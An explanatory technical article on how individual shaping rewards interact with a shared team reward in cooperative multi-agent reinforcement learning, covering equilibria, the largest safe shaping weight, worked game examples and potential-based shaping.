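# When individual rewards and a team reward disagree in cooperative multi-agent learning

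## Background: a shared reward and a reward for each agent

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents (programs that observe, act and adjust their behaviour by trial and error) learn to do a task together. Researchers apply it to problems such as controlling warehouse robots, traffic signals and teams of players in video games. In the standard form of the problem, the whole team receives one number after each step, the team reward, and every agent learns from it. The team reward is often too rare or too vague to learn from, so designers frequently give each agent its own additional reward, for example for moving closer to a target or exploring somewhere new. This can greatly speed up learning, but it also changes each agent's incentives, and sometimes the agents will no longer settle on the behaviour that earns the most team reward.

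### The cooperative setting

The usual mathematical model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), which Amato (2024) describes in detail in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. The model has N agents and a set of states. A state s is a complete description of the world at one moment (in football, the position and speed of the ball and of every player). At each step all the agents choose their actions at the same time, and the list of their choices, a = (a_1, …, a_N), is the joint action. The state and the joint action together determine the team reward T(s, a) and the probabilities of the next state.

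No agent sees the state directly. Each one receives an observation, usually partial and local, and has only its own history of observations and actions to go on. A policy π_i is a rule that gives, for every history agent i might have, the probability of each action. One policy for each agent, taken together, makes a joint policy π = (π_1, …, π_N). Its expected team return is

J_T(π) = E[T_0 + γT_1 + γ²T_2 + …]

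where T_t is the team reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a goal 100 steps away counts for about 37% of a goal now.

In the worst case, finding the best joint policy takes computation that Amato describes as essentially doubly exponential. Practical methods therefore search for good policies, usually without proof that they are the best.

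Training usually takes place in a simulator, where all information can be made available. Most current methods therefore use centralised training for decentralised execution, in which the training algorithm uses the observations and actions of all the agents, and sometimes the true state, but each finished policy uses only its own agent's history. A common version trains a critic, a neural network that estimates the team return from all the agents' information, and uses those estimates to adjust the separate policies. After training, the agents act without the critic. Central information makes the estimates more accurate, but it cannot make up for a reward that the agents rarely receive.

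### Why the team reward alone often fails

In football, passes happen constantly but goals are rare, so a team rewarded only for goals seldom receives a reward. In *Individual Reward Assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained agents in Google Research Football, a match simulator. They set the team reward to 1 when the team scored and 0 at all other times, in episodes of up to 3,000 steps. Untrained agents act almost at random, which seldom produces a goal. While the team reward stays at 0, all policies look equally good, and the learning algorithm has no basis for improving them. Suppose that a goal takes five good decisions in a row and that an untrained team makes each with a probability of one in ten. Only one attempt in 100,000 would then earn any reward.

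Even when the team reward arrives, an agent may learn little from it about its own behaviour. This is the credit assignment problem. Like a single learner, a team member has to work out which of its past actions led to a reward, but it also has to work out whether its actions contributed at all. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) gives a simple example. Two agents gather resources on a grid that each can only partly see, and every resource collected adds 1 to the team reward. Agent A walks away from a resource it can see just as agent B collects a different one elsewhere. Agent A receives the reward too, so its learning algorithm reinforces walking away.

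Over many episodes such coincidences should average out if B's successes don't depend on A's choices, but this takes longer in a larger team. If T is the sum of N independent contributions with the same variance, an agent's own contribution accounts for 1/N of the variance in the reward it learns from, or a twentieth in a team of twenty. The teammates are also learning, so the average itself keeps changing. In *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) call these misattributed signals spurious rewards. They cite Claus and Boutilier (1998), who found that independent learners could not tell a teammate's experiments from chance, and failed on a game with two agents, three actions each and no states.

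Sunehag and colleagues also describe the lazy agent problem, in which one agent learns something useful and the other learns to do nothing because its early attempts get in the first agent's way and lower the team reward. In their football illustration, one of two players becomes the better scorer. The weaker player's shots lead to worse results on average, so it learns to stop shooting. The team reward is accurate here, because the team does score more at that point in training when the weaker player holds back. But the weaker player loses practice that might have given the team two scorers, and T does not measure that loss. *Value-Decomposition Networks* reports the problem even when one central learner controls both agents, so sharing information does not remove it by itself.

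*Learning Independently from Causality in Multi-Agent Environments* (2023) documents a lazy agent in a simulated warehouse, where one of the independently trained agents carried almost no boxes but still received the team reward. The count comes from a single episode, so it is weak evidence of how common the problem is. Because the episode succeeded, a designer who looked only at the team reward would have had no reason to suspect an idle agent.

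### What designers add

The common remedy is to give each agent i, in addition to the team reward T, an individual reward r_i that depends more directly on what that agent does.

Many individual rewards are hand-written. For their football agents, Wang and colleagues rewarded successful passes and shots from promising positions, and penalised players for running off the pitch or losing the ball. In another task, five slow predators chase two faster prey. The team receives a reward of 20 only when more than one predator touches the same prey. Each predator's individual reward includes a penalty for its distance from the nearest prey and 5 points for touching one. A predator therefore gets useful feedback at every step, long before the first joint capture, but its individual reward does not reflect the need for a second predator.

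Exploration bonuses reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar situations. A typical design trains a network to predict some quantity and uses the prediction error as the bonus, because large errors suggest that a situation is unfamiliar. Influence rewards go to an agent whose behaviour affects its teammates. Amato describes two versions, EITI and EDTI. EITI measures how strongly an agent's state and action affect a teammate's state, and EDTI also considers whether the interaction changes the agents' expected value.

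Each agent's reward can also be learned. *LIIR* (Learning Individual Intrinsic Reward) trains a separate reward function for each agent. The agent's policy learns from the sum of the team reward and this learned reward, while the algorithm adjusts the reward function to increase the team return of the resulting policies. Other designs try to isolate an agent's contribution. For example, a difference reward is T minus the reward the team would have received without that agent.

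Many papers use "intrinsic" only for exploration bonuses, influence rewards and learned rewards, because the learning system produces them. They call a bonus that a person has written, such as one for passing, a "shaping" or "individual" reward. The source of a bonus doesn't affect incentives, because an agent that trains on T plus a bonus responds to the total.

### Two ways of combining the rewards

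How the designer adds the individual rewards to T matters more. Wang and colleagues identify two usual methods. One gives each agent the team reward plus its own individual reward:

R_i = T + λr_i

Here R_i is the shaped reward, the quantity on which agent i actually trains, and λ is a weight that sets how much the individual reward counts against the team reward. The other method pools the individual rewards and gives every agent the same total:

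R = T + λ(r_1 + r_2 + … + r_N)

Wang and colleagues describe the pooled method as splitting the total reward equally among the agents, which changes the scale of the rewards but not the structure.

Pooling keeps all the agents on one shared objective, but that objective is no longer T. A team with large passing bonuses may get more reward by passing than by scoring. Pooling also brings back much of the credit assignment problem. If one player runs off the pitch, every teammate shares the penalty, including those who did nothing wrong.

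With separate rewards, the feedback stays clear, but the agents no longer have the same objective. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, compare this to paying footballers for each goal they score. The players all still prefer to win, but one who could pass to a better-placed teammate now has a reason to shoot instead, and the others can no longer rely on the pass. Situations like this, in which the agents' interests only partly overlap, are called mixed-motive games.

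The weight λ needs tuning under either method, and even a small value can have a large effect when the individual reward is collected often. If each pass earns a bonus of 0.1 and each goal earns a reward of 1, a player who completes fifty passes in a match collects 5, as much as the team earns from five goals.

### Best responses, equilibria and the team optimum

With some game theory, we can say exactly when an added reward has changed the outcome. Let J_i(π) be agent i's expected discounted return under whichever reward it trains on, and let π_−i be the policies of all the other agents.

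A best response is a policy that earns agent i as much as possible while the other agents keep their policies fixed:

π_i ∈ argmax J_i(π′_i, π_−i), over all policies π′_i open to agent i

A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy in which every agent's policy is a best response to the rest. No agent can gain by a unilateral change, meaning a change of its own policy while all the others keep theirs:

J_i(π_i, π_−i) ≥ J_i(π′_i, π_−i), for every agent i and every alternative π′_i

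This inequality applies to the return from the start of an episode. Maisonhaute and colleagues give a stricter version that must hold for the return from every state.

A team optimum is a joint policy with the highest expected team return:

J_T(π) ≥ J_T(π′), for every joint policy π′

The definition of a team optimum always refers to T, even when the agents train on something else.

When the agents train on T alone, J_i equals J_T for every agent, so every team optimum is a Nash equilibrium. If one agent changes its policy at a team optimum, the new joint policy cannot have a higher team return. The agent's own return is the team return, so it gains nothing from the change. A finite Dec-POMDP always has a team optimum, so under T alone at least one Nash equilibrium maximizes the team return.

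The proof assumes that every agent has the same return as the team. This is no longer true when R_i = T + λr_i, and an agent has a reason to leave the team optimum whenever its weighted gain in r_i exceeds the loss in T. With pooled rewards, the proof still applies, but to the joint policy that maximises the pooled total, which need not be a team optimum.

But an equilibrium under T need not be a team optimum. Suppose attacker A can pass or keep the ball, and attacker B can run into space or stay. The numbers, invented for illustration, are the team reward for each combination of actions.

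| | B runs | B stays |
|---|---|---|
| **A passes** | 10 | −10 |
| **A keeps the ball** | −10 | 4 |

Passing and running is the team optimum, and it is an equilibrium. Keeping and staying is also an equilibrium. From there, if A alone starts to pass, or B alone starts to run, the team reward falls from 4 to −10, so the two players would have to change together to reach the optimum.

Learning can easily end up at the worse equilibrium. If B runs in only a quarter of the attacks early in training, passing earns A an average of ¼ × 10 + ¾ × (−10) = −5, while keeping the ball earns ¼ × (−10) + ¾ × 4 = 0.5. A learns to keep the ball, which makes running even less rewarding for B. The table is symmetrical, so each player becomes more cautious whenever the other takes the bold action less than about 41% of the time. Maisonhaute and colleagues list this as a known difficulty of independent learning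 called shadowed equilibria, in which the penalties for failed coordination hide the best combination of actions. Taking turns does not solve the problem either. If one agent at a time learns a best response until nobody can improve, the agents reach a Nash equilibrium, but Amato notes that it could be good or bad.

A well-chosen individual reward can remove the worse equilibrium. If B receives a bonus of 15 for running, running becomes the better choice for B whatever A does. A then earns 10 by passing and −10 by keeping the ball, so A passes, and the team optimum is the only equilibrium left. A bonus of more than 20 for staying would instead leave only the equilibrium worth 4.

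## When an added reward rules out the team's best outcome

An individual reward can remove a bad equilibrium, as the bonus for running did in the passing example. It can also remove the team optimum, as a large enough bonus for staying did. The same reward can often do either, depending on its weight.

### The Go/Wait game

In the Go/Wait game, two agents each choose Go or Wait once, at the same time. The task requires both of them at the same spot, so T is 10 if both Go and 0 otherwise. The designer adds an individual reward to encourage approaching the spot and discourage collisions. An agent receives 2 if it Goes alone, −3 if both Go (because they collide) and 0 if it Waits. The agents can't do the task without colliding, so this reward penalizes them for completing it, even though each part of the reward looks sensible. Wang and colleagues built a similar conflict into a simulated task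 called Attack.

With R_i = T + λr_i, each agent's shaped reward is:

| | Teammate Goes | Teammate Waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent Goes** | 10 − 3λ | 2λ |
| **Agent Waits** | 0 | 0 |

The team does best when both agents Go, whatever the value of the weight λ. But λ determines whether agents that train on this table will stay at that outcome.

### Three grades of agreement

A designer who asks whether the shaped reward "agrees" with T could mean at least three things.

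One condition is that both rewards have the same optimal joint policies. This is easy to define with a pooled reward, since there is only one number to maximise. With separate rewards, different joint policies may be best for different agents, so a natural substitute is to maximise the sum of their shaped rewards. In the Go/Wait game, this sum is 20 − 6λ if both agents Go and 2λ if only one does, so both designs have the same optimum as long as λ is below 2.5.

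The team optimum can still be a Nash equilibrium under the shaped rewards. Another outcome might give the agents higher shaped rewards, but no agent can increase its own by changing its policy alone.

The most demanding condition is that whenever one agent changes its policy and the others don't, its shaped return must rise if the team return T rises, fall if T falls, and stay the same if T does. T is then called an ordinal potential of the shaped game. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, describes the consequence for learning: if agents only make changes that improve their own reward, they also raise the potential and, in a finite game, must eventually stop at an equilibrium. Factored rewards are meant to produce this kind of agreement.

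If every unilateral change has the same ranking, the team optimum is always an equilibrium, because no change from it raises T and so none raises any agent's shaped return. Otherwise, having one kind of agreement doesn't guarantee another:

- At λ = 3 in the Go/Wait game, the summed reward is 2 if both Go and 6 if only one does, so the optimal joint policy has changed. But both Going is still an equilibrium, and in fact the only one.
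- Suppose the individual reward instead pays 11 to an agent that Waits while its teammate Goes, and takes 11 from the teammate. The two amounts cancel, so the summed reward is always 2T and the optimal joint policy is the same at any weight. But at λ = 1 an agent whose teammate Goes earns 11 by Waiting and only 10 by Going, so it leaves the team optimum.
- In the passing example, suppose a shared bonus raises the reward for keeping the ball and staying from 4 to 12. Every unilateral change has the same ranking as before, since both 4 and 12 are better than −10. But keeping and staying is now the best outcome in the table, ahead of passing and running at 10.

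Identical rankings have the drawback of preserving the bad equilibria along with the good one, because the same comparisons define both. In a small example by Garrido-Merchán, the potential is 2 at one equilibrium and 3 at the other, and two greedy learners reach one or the other depending on where they start. At small positive weights, the Go/Wait reward ranks some changes differently from T. If the teammate Waits, an agent that switches from Wait to Go gains 2λ while T stays at 0. This disagreement helps because it gives the agents a reason to stop Waiting. A designer who wants to remove a bad equilibrium therefore has to give up identical rankings, and should check instead whether the team optimum is still an equilibrium.

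### Three senses of "cannot be reached"

People also use "the agents can't reach the best outcome" for three different problems.

When a reward is added, the team's best outcome may no longer be optimal under the reward the agents train on. This matters most when one algorithm searches over joint policies to maximise a pooled reward, because a successful search will then lead the whole team to a different outcome.

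An added reward rules out the team's best outcome when it makes at least one agent better off deviating from that outcome, so the outcome is no longer an equilibrium. Training for longer or exploring more won't fix this, because even an agent that has learned its rewards accurately gets more by deviating.

The team's best outcome may also be an equilibrium that the learners never find. At λ = 0, the Go/Wait agents train on T alone, and the team optimum is an equilibrium. Both Waiting is also an equilibrium, since an agent that Goes alone still earns 0. If the teammate Goes with probability p, Going earns 10p on average and Waiting earns 0, so the advantage of Going shrinks to zero as p does. In a one-step game, a little random exploration should be enough to move the agents away from both Waiting. But if Going takes a long run of correct moves, two untrained agents will almost never complete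 it together. This is an exploration failure, and it can happen even when the shaped reward and the team reward are identical.

When the individual reward rules out the team's best outcome, the remedy is usually to reduce that reward's weight, but an exploration failure may require increasing it.

### The largest safe weight

To find how large λ can be before an agent has a reason to leave, let π* be a team optimum and suppose that agent i makes a unilateral change to π′_i. Let J_ri be the expected return from agent i's individual reward alone. The change has two effects:

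team's loss: L = J_T(π*) − J_T(π′_i, π*_−i)

individual gain: G = J_ri(π′_i, π*_−i) − J_ri(π*)

L can't be negative, because π* has the highest team return. G can be positive or negative. Agent i's shaped return is J_T + λJ_ri, so the change alters it by λG − L. The agent has no reason to make the change if

λG ≤ L

The team optimum is an equilibrium exactly when this holds for every agent and every unilateral change. If G is zero or negative, it holds at any weight. If G is positive, dividing by G gives λ ≤ L/G. The largest safe weight is therefore the smallest of these ratios:

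λ_max = min L/G, over all agents and all unilateral changes with G > 0

If no change has a positive G, every weight is safe. At exactly λ_max, some agent is indifferent between keeping its optimal policy and switching, so the optimum is still an equilibrium, but a fragile one. Only deterministic policies need to be checked, because when the other agents' policies are fixed, a randomised policy earns an average of what deterministic ones would earn, which can't exceed the best of them. A team with several optima has a separate λ_max for each.

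Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, derived the same threshold by starting with selfish players and asking how much of the social welfare (the sum of everyone's payoffs) must be added to each player's payoff before a social optimum becomes an equilibrium. Their weight is on social welfare, so it is the reciprocal of λ. They call G/L the appeal factor of a change, and the weight must be at least the largest appeal factor. The same algebra holds for any team reward T, even one that is not a sum of individual payoffs.

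One example is a public goods game, in which n players pay into a fund that multiplies the money by c and splits it equally. A player who holds back one unit keeps 1 but loses c/n from the fund, for a gain of G = 1 − c/n, while the group loses L = c − 1. With c = 2, the largest safe weight, L/G, is 2 for four players and about 1.02 for a hundred, so a weight that is safe for a small team may not be safe for a large one. In an n-player Prisoner's Dilemma, where a cooperator pays c to give b to each of the others, the largest safe weight is (b(n − 1) − c)/c, which grows with the size of the group.

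When an agent can gain by leaving a team optimum without reducing the team's reward, L = 0 and G > 0. The ratio L/G is then zero, so no positive weight is safe for that optimum. This often does little harm, because the agent moves to another team optimum that the added reward does not rule out. Apt and Schäfer call an optimum stable if no player gains by moving alone to another optimum. They prove that any finite game with at least one stable optimum, including any finite game with a unique optimum, has a finite selfishness level, so some positive λ is safe.

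They also give a game in which no optimal pair of choices is stable. Each player shows heads, tails or the edge of a coin. If both avoid the edge, one player wins 1 from the other when the sides match and loses 1 when they don't. If either shows the edge, both lose 1. All four combinations of heads and tails give the maximum welfare, but in each one a player can gain 2 by switching sides, without changing welfare. The only equilibrium without randomisation is for both to show the edge, which is the worst outcome, and this remains true however much welfare is added to the players' rewards. If the players may randomise, choosing heads or tails with equal probability is also an equilibrium, and it gives the maximum welfare.

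Durugkar, Liebman and Stone (2020), in *Balancing Individual Preferences and Shared Objectives in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, studied the version closest to reward design. Each agent trains on α times the team reward plus 1 − α times its own. They show that the team optimum is an equilibrium if α > G/(G + L) for every change, which is equivalent to λ < L/G because λ = (1 − α)/α. The inequality is strict because they want an agent to lose by leaving the optimum, not just fail to gain.

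Large individual weights can therefore be safe if the individual rewards conflict little with the task. In one of Durugkar and colleagues' experiments, four predators had to surround a prey on a 10 × 10 grid, and each had a preferred way of hunting. The best mix they found gave the team reward a share of between 0.09 and 0.35, depending on the agent, which corresponds to λ between about 2 and 10. The predators caught the prey in 17.68 steps on average, which Durugkar and colleagues report as more than twice as good as their strongest baseline. But most of the preferences came from policies that could already catch the prey, and the agents began training from imitations of their preferred policies. The experiment is therefore evidence that a heavy weight can help when the individual rewards roughly agree with the task, but not that it would help with a poorly chosen reward.

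### What the weight does in the Go/Wait game

When both agents Go, either agent's only alternative is to Wait. An agent that switches lowers the team reward by 10 but avoids the collision penalty of 3, so L = 10, G = 3 and λ_max = 10/3 ≈ 3.33.

At λ = 0, both agents Going and both Waiting are equilibria. For any λ between 0 and 10/3, both entries in the Go row of the table are positive, so Going is dominant, meaning it is better than Waiting whatever the teammate does. The shaping has removed the bad equilibrium, where both Wait, and both Going is now the only one. The 2λ term causes this by rewarding an agent for Going alone, which earns the team nothing.

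Some weights in this range are better for learning than others. At λ = 0.01, an agent with a Waiting teammate gains only 0.02 by Going, which a learner with noisy estimates could easily miss. At λ = 3.3, an agent with a Going teammate gains only 0.1 by Going. The smaller of these two gains is largest at λ = 2, where Going is better by 4 whether the teammate Waits or Goes.

Above 10/3, both Going is ruled out. At λ = 5, the table looks like this:

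| | Teammate Goes | Teammate Waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent Goes** | −5 | 10 |
| **Agent Waits** | 0 | 0 |

Going is now the better choice for each agent only if the other Waits. If neither agent randomises, the game has two equilibria. In each, one agent Goes, the other Waits, and the team reward is zero.

In another equilibrium, both agents randomise. If the teammate Goes with probability p, Going earns an average of −5p + 10(1 − p), or 10 − 15p. This equals the 0 from Waiting when p = 2/3, so if each agent Goes two thirds of the time, neither can do better by changing. Both then Go in 4/9 of the games, and the average team reward is about 4.4. A ruled-out outcome can appear in almost half of all episodes, but the agents don't sustain it, because whenever both Go, each would have earned more by Waiting.

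The randomised equilibrium is also unstable if the agents learn separately. If one agent Goes 70% of the time, Going is worth −0.5 to the other, which learns to Wait more. That makes Going more attractive to the first agent, and the pair drifts towards one Going and one Waiting. Agents that share a policy network and have identical observations can't learn different policies, so they may keep Going about two thirds of the time. A designer who saw a success rate of 44% might conclude that they needed more training.

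In this game, pooling the individual rewards lowers the largest safe weight λ from 3.33 to 1.25. Each agent then trains on T + λ(r_1 + r_2), which is 10 − 6λ if both Go, 2λ if one Goes and 0 if both Wait. Both Going is an equilibrium as long as 10 − 6λ ≥ 2λ, which means λ can be at most 1.25. The limit is lower because an agent that switches to Waiting avoids its own collision penalty of 3 and is also rewarded for its teammate's improvement from −3 to 2, so it gains 8λ from the individual rewards instead of 3λ.

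In experiments, learning agents do not always behave as an equilibrium calculation predicts. Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022), in *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning*, trained 30 agents on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, divided into teams whose members shared their rewards equally. Cooperating lowers an agent's own reward by c and raises its partner's by b. They calculate that, in a single round, an agent has a reason to cooperate if its chance of meeting a teammate is at least 2c/(b + c). With c = 1 and b = 5 or 10, seven of the twelve team arrangements fell below this threshold, but agents in all twelve still earned about as much as a population with fully shared rewards. With b = 2, the results did follow the incentives.

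But the threshold assumes one round with a partner whose team is unknown. The trained agents met repeatedly and could see their partner's team, and repeated play can support cooperation that a single round can't. So the experiment shows that a condition derived for one round can be unreliable in a longer game, but not that learners will stay at an outcome that is actually ruled out.

### Why a safe weight can still do harm

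The condition λ ≤ λ_max guarantees that the team optimum is an equilibrium, but not that the agents will find it. An individual reward can make them less likely to find it even when the condition holds. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that arbitrary rewards for each agent may stabilise undesirable conventions.

In the passing example, running is better for B only if A passes often enough. A bonus for staying raises that threshold from about 41% of the time to 71% with a bonus of 10 and 97% with a bonus of 19. Both bonuses are below the limit of 20, so the team's best outcome is still an equilibrium. But early in training, when A rarely passes, a larger bonus makes B more likely to learn to stay.

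Individual rewards can also lead agents to the team optimum. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Decentralized Learnable Reward Shaping* (2025) states as a theorem that the equilibrium of individually shaped objectives need not be the team optimum, and the Go/Wait game at λ = 5 proves this. The paper's proof sketch includes a stronger claim, that individual optimisation can't recover coordinated behaviour if each agent's reward depends only on its own state and action. This is too strong as a general claim, because the bonus of 15 for running depended only on B's own action and left the team optimum as the only equilibrium.

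Agents also don't all need the same weight. With separate rewards, the condition for agent i involves only its own weight, so a single weight for all agents has to be low enough for the most tempted one. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) finds a related effect when players give each other part of their rewards. In its three-player "cyclical" Prisoner's Dilemma, each player can keep at most 3/5 of its own reward if each shares equally with the others, but up to 3/4 if the shares are tailored to the game.

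Which agent gets which weight also matters. *Learning Coordinated Preference for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which two agents each choose a number. The team reward favours numbers that are a certain distance apart and centred on zero, while two individual objectives favour +1 and −1. If both agents use the same weights for the two objectives, the best equilibrium has a team return of about −1.56. Giving the agents different weights can raise it to −1.5, but swapping those weights between the agents lowers it to −1.75, so different weights help only if each agent gets the right ones.

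### Tasks with many steps

The derivation of λ_max used expected returns, so it also applies to tasks with many steps. In those tasks, L and G are differences in discounted return over a whole episode, and a unilateral change is a change to one agent's whole policy, which may affect its behaviour in many states. As Garrido-Merchán notes, an agent whose teammates' policies are frozen faces an ordinary single-agent problem. The agent will stay at the team optimum exactly when its current policy solves that problem under the shaped reward.

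Comparing rewards one step at a time can be very misleading. Suppose two agents earn a team reward of 10 by walking to a goal 20 steps away, and an agent collects an individual reward of 0.1 for each step it spends at the start. A weight of 1 on the individual reward is too large, even though the team reward is a hundred times the individual reward for one step. With γ = 0.99, the team reward is worth 10 × 0.99²⁰, or about 8.18, at the start of the episode. An agent that delays for k steps collects individual rewards worth 10(1 − 0.99^k) and reduces the value of the team reward by 8.18(1 − 0.99^k). The ratio of the loss to the gain is 0.818 for any delay, so the agent benefits from delaying whenever the weight is above 0.818.

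At weights between 0.818 and about 4.5, the agent gains most by waiting until there is just enough time left to reach the goal. The team still succeeds in every episode, but as late as possible. Above about 4.5, the agent stops going to the goal at all. A designer who tracked only the success rate would miss the delay and set the limit at about 4.5, more than five times the correct value of 0.818.

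Durugkar and colleagues suggest extending their one-step condition to longer tasks by repeating it at each step. That works if each step is a separate game, but most actions also affect what happens later. At the start, walking and staying both earn an immediate team reward of 0, but staying also earns an individual reward of 0.1. Judged on immediate rewards alone, staying doesn't reduce the team's reward, so no positive weight would be safe. The payoff for each action therefore has to include the discounted value of everything that follows. Garrido-Merchán calls the game with these payoffs the induced stage game. In that game, a one-step delay reduces the team's payoff by 1% of 8.18, or 0.0818. Dividing by the individual gain of 0.1 gives 0.818 again.

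Calculating the threshold exactly requires knowing the team optimum and the returns from every change, which are rarely available in a large task. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates a similar threshold by training agents. Each agent keeps a share of its own reward, and the rest is divided equally among the others. The possible splits range from selfish agents to agents that all train on the team total. The method starts with selfish policies and gradually increases the amount shared to find the point where the total reward matches the best measured.

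In one seven-player game, the total reward averaged 540 when each agent counted its own reward 2.5 times as much as each other player's. The average fell to 295 at a ratio of 3 and to 208 at a ratio of 5. If each agent's reward is written as T + λr_i, where T is the total and r_i is the agent's own reward, these ratios correspond to λ = 1.5, 2 and 4, so the estimated limit on λ lies between 1.5 and 2. Each average comes from five runs, and the results vary widely above the limit.

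This estimate doesn't distinguish between an optimum that the incentives rule out and one that the learners failed to find. Willis and colleagues start from selfish policies, far from cooperation, so that reaching a good outcome is strong evidence that the incentives favour it. A bad outcome is weaker evidence that the incentives rule out the team optimum, which might still be an equilibrium at λ = 2 that the agents couldn't reach from where they started.

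## Shaping rewards that leave the equilibria unchanged

Finding the largest safe weight requires either knowledge of the team optimum or many training runs. A designer can avoid both by choosing individual rewards whose total over an episode does not depend on what the agents do. The gain G is then zero for every unilateral change, so every weight is safe. Potential-based shaping does this by rewarding each agent for changes in a function of the state.

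### Potentials for one agent and for several

Suppose a robot earns a bonus of 1 for every step towards its goal and nothing for a step away. It can step back and forth, collecting 1 every other step without ever reaching the goal. Devlin and Kudenko (2011) warn in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* that some earlier multi-agent experiments used bonuses that allowed such loops, which had already misled a single learning agent.

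Ng, Harada and Russell proposed a remedy for single agents in 1999. The designer chooses a potential Φ, a function that gives every state a number, and adds this reward whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

γ must be the learner's own discount factor, and Φ must be zero wherever an episode ends. If the potential is 4 in one cell and 5 in the next, then (ignoring the discount) a step forwards earns a reward of 1 and a step back earns −1, so the two steps together add nothing. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that this shaping reward leaves a single agent's optimal policies unchanged, whatever potential the designer picks.

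With several agents, each can have its own potential Φ_i, and some can have none. Agent i then trains on

R_i = T + λF_i, where F_i(s, s′) = γΦ_i(s′) − Φ_i(s)

A potential usually expresses a guess about which states are promising. *An Empirical Study of Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Advice* tested the method in RoboCup KeepAway, a football exercise in which one team tries to keep the ball from the other. Its shaping schemes encouraged players, for example, to keep a minimum distance from teammates or to take on specific roles. Because training takes place in a simulator, a potential can depend on the full state even when the agent's policy receives only part of it.

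### Why every return shifts by the same amount

The proof is a sum in which almost everything cancels. Take an episode that passes through the states s_0, s_1, s_2 and s_3. The discounted total of agent i's shaping rewards is

[γΦ_i(s_1) − Φ_i(s_0)] + γ[γΦ_i(s_2) − Φ_i(s_1)] + γ²[γΦ_i(s_3) − Φ_i(s_2)]

The first bracket adds γΦ_i(s_1) and the second subtracts it. The same happens with γ²Φ_i(s_2), which leaves γ³Φ_i(s_3) − Φ_i(s_0). For an episode of N steps, the total is

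γ^N Φ_i(s_N) − Φ_i(s_0)

The first term is zero because the potential is zero at the end. (In a task that never ends, it shrinks to nothing as N grows, as long as γ is below 1 and the potential stays within bounds.) Only the potential of the first state remains, and the agents have no control over where an episode starts. For every joint policy π, therefore,

J_i(π) = J_T(π) − λE[Φ_i(s_0)]

The last term is the same for every joint policy, so any two joint policies differ by the same amount in agent i's shaped return as in team return. This includes pairs in which one policy is a unilateral change from the other, so the shaped rewards have the same Nash equilibria as T, as well as the same optimal joint policies. This result is stronger than that of an ordinal potential, which only guarantees agreement on unilateral changes, and it holds whether or not the agents can see the whole state.

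The potential doesn't have to stay fixed during training. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that it can change over time if the reward uses the potential each state had when the agents arrived there:

F(s, t, s′, t′) = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

Here t and t′ are the times of arrival at s and s′. The system adds a state's potential on arrival and subtracts the same value on departure, so the sum still cancels. If the system updates the potential in between and subtracts the new value, each step leaves a remainder. Devlin and Kudenko showed that an agent can settle on a policy while its potential is still changing, which other researchers had argued was impossible. They illustrated this with random potentials that never settle. The result matters for potentials that a program learns or replaces during training.

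### For every game, or for some game

*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2011) proves a two-part theorem about stochastic games, which have many states and allow each player its own reward. A team with a shared reward is a special case. The shaping rewards the theorem covers depend only on the states before and after a move.

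- Sufficiency: if every player's shaping reward comes from a potential, the shaped game and the original game have the same Nash equilibria. This holds for all transition probabilities and all original rewards.
- Necessity: if the shaping rewards do not come from potentials, there may exist transition probabilities and original rewards for which an equilibrium of the shaped game is not an equilibrium of the original.

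Devlin and Kudenko published a proof of sufficiency while the article by Lu and colleagues was under review, but the article's proof of necessity was new for games.

Its proof builds a game with three states in which player 1 can go straight from the first state to the third and final one, or take a detour through the second. The other players' actions have no effect. Suppose the shaping reward is 2 for moving from the first state to the second and 0 for every other move. No potential can produce this shaping reward. Since both moves into the final state give 0, the first two states would need a potential of zero, and the move between them would then also give 0. Now let the original reward be 1 for going straight and 0 for the detour. Player 1 should go straight under the original reward, but shaping raises the detour's total to 2 and makes it the better choice. The example also covers teams,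 because the original reward could go to all the players.

The original reward of 1 for going straight was chosen to make the example work. If that reward were 5, player 1 would still go straight under the shaped reward, and the same bonus would do no harm. The gain G is 2 in both tasks, but the loss L rises from 1 to 5, so the largest safe weight, λ_max, rises from 0.5 to 2.5.

The necessity half means only that a shaping reward without a potential is not guaranteed to preserve the equilibria of every task. Such a reward may still preserve the equilibria of a particular task, and a designer who knows something about L and G can often show that it does.

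### Two ways to lose the guarantee

The proof assumes that the potential is zero at the end of the episode and that the shaping uses the same discount factor as the learner. Practical systems often violate one of these conditions.

If the potential is not zero when an episode ends, the term γ^N Φ_i(s_N) stays in the sum, and the agents can change it because they control where the episode ends. Suppose two robots push a box. If both push, the box reaches the loading bay, the team earns 10 and the episode ends. If robot 1 holds back, the box stops by a wall, the team earns 8 and the episode ends there. The designer has given robot 1 a potential of 5 by the wall, which is close to its charger, and zero everywhere else. With γ = 0.9 and a weight of 1, robot 1 earns 10 by pushing and 8 + 0.9 × 5 = 12.5 by holding back, so the team optimum is no longer an equilibrium. Robot 1 is rewarded for the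 rise in potential, and the episode ends before a fall can cancel that reward. Setting the potential to zero in both end states restores the original 10 and 8.

The same problem arises when an episode runs out of time, because the agents may stop in a state with a high potential. The usual correction is to treat the end of every episode as a separate state with a potential of zero, so the last step subtracts whatever potential remains. The cancellation depends on this subtraction, even though it can look like a penalty for finishing.

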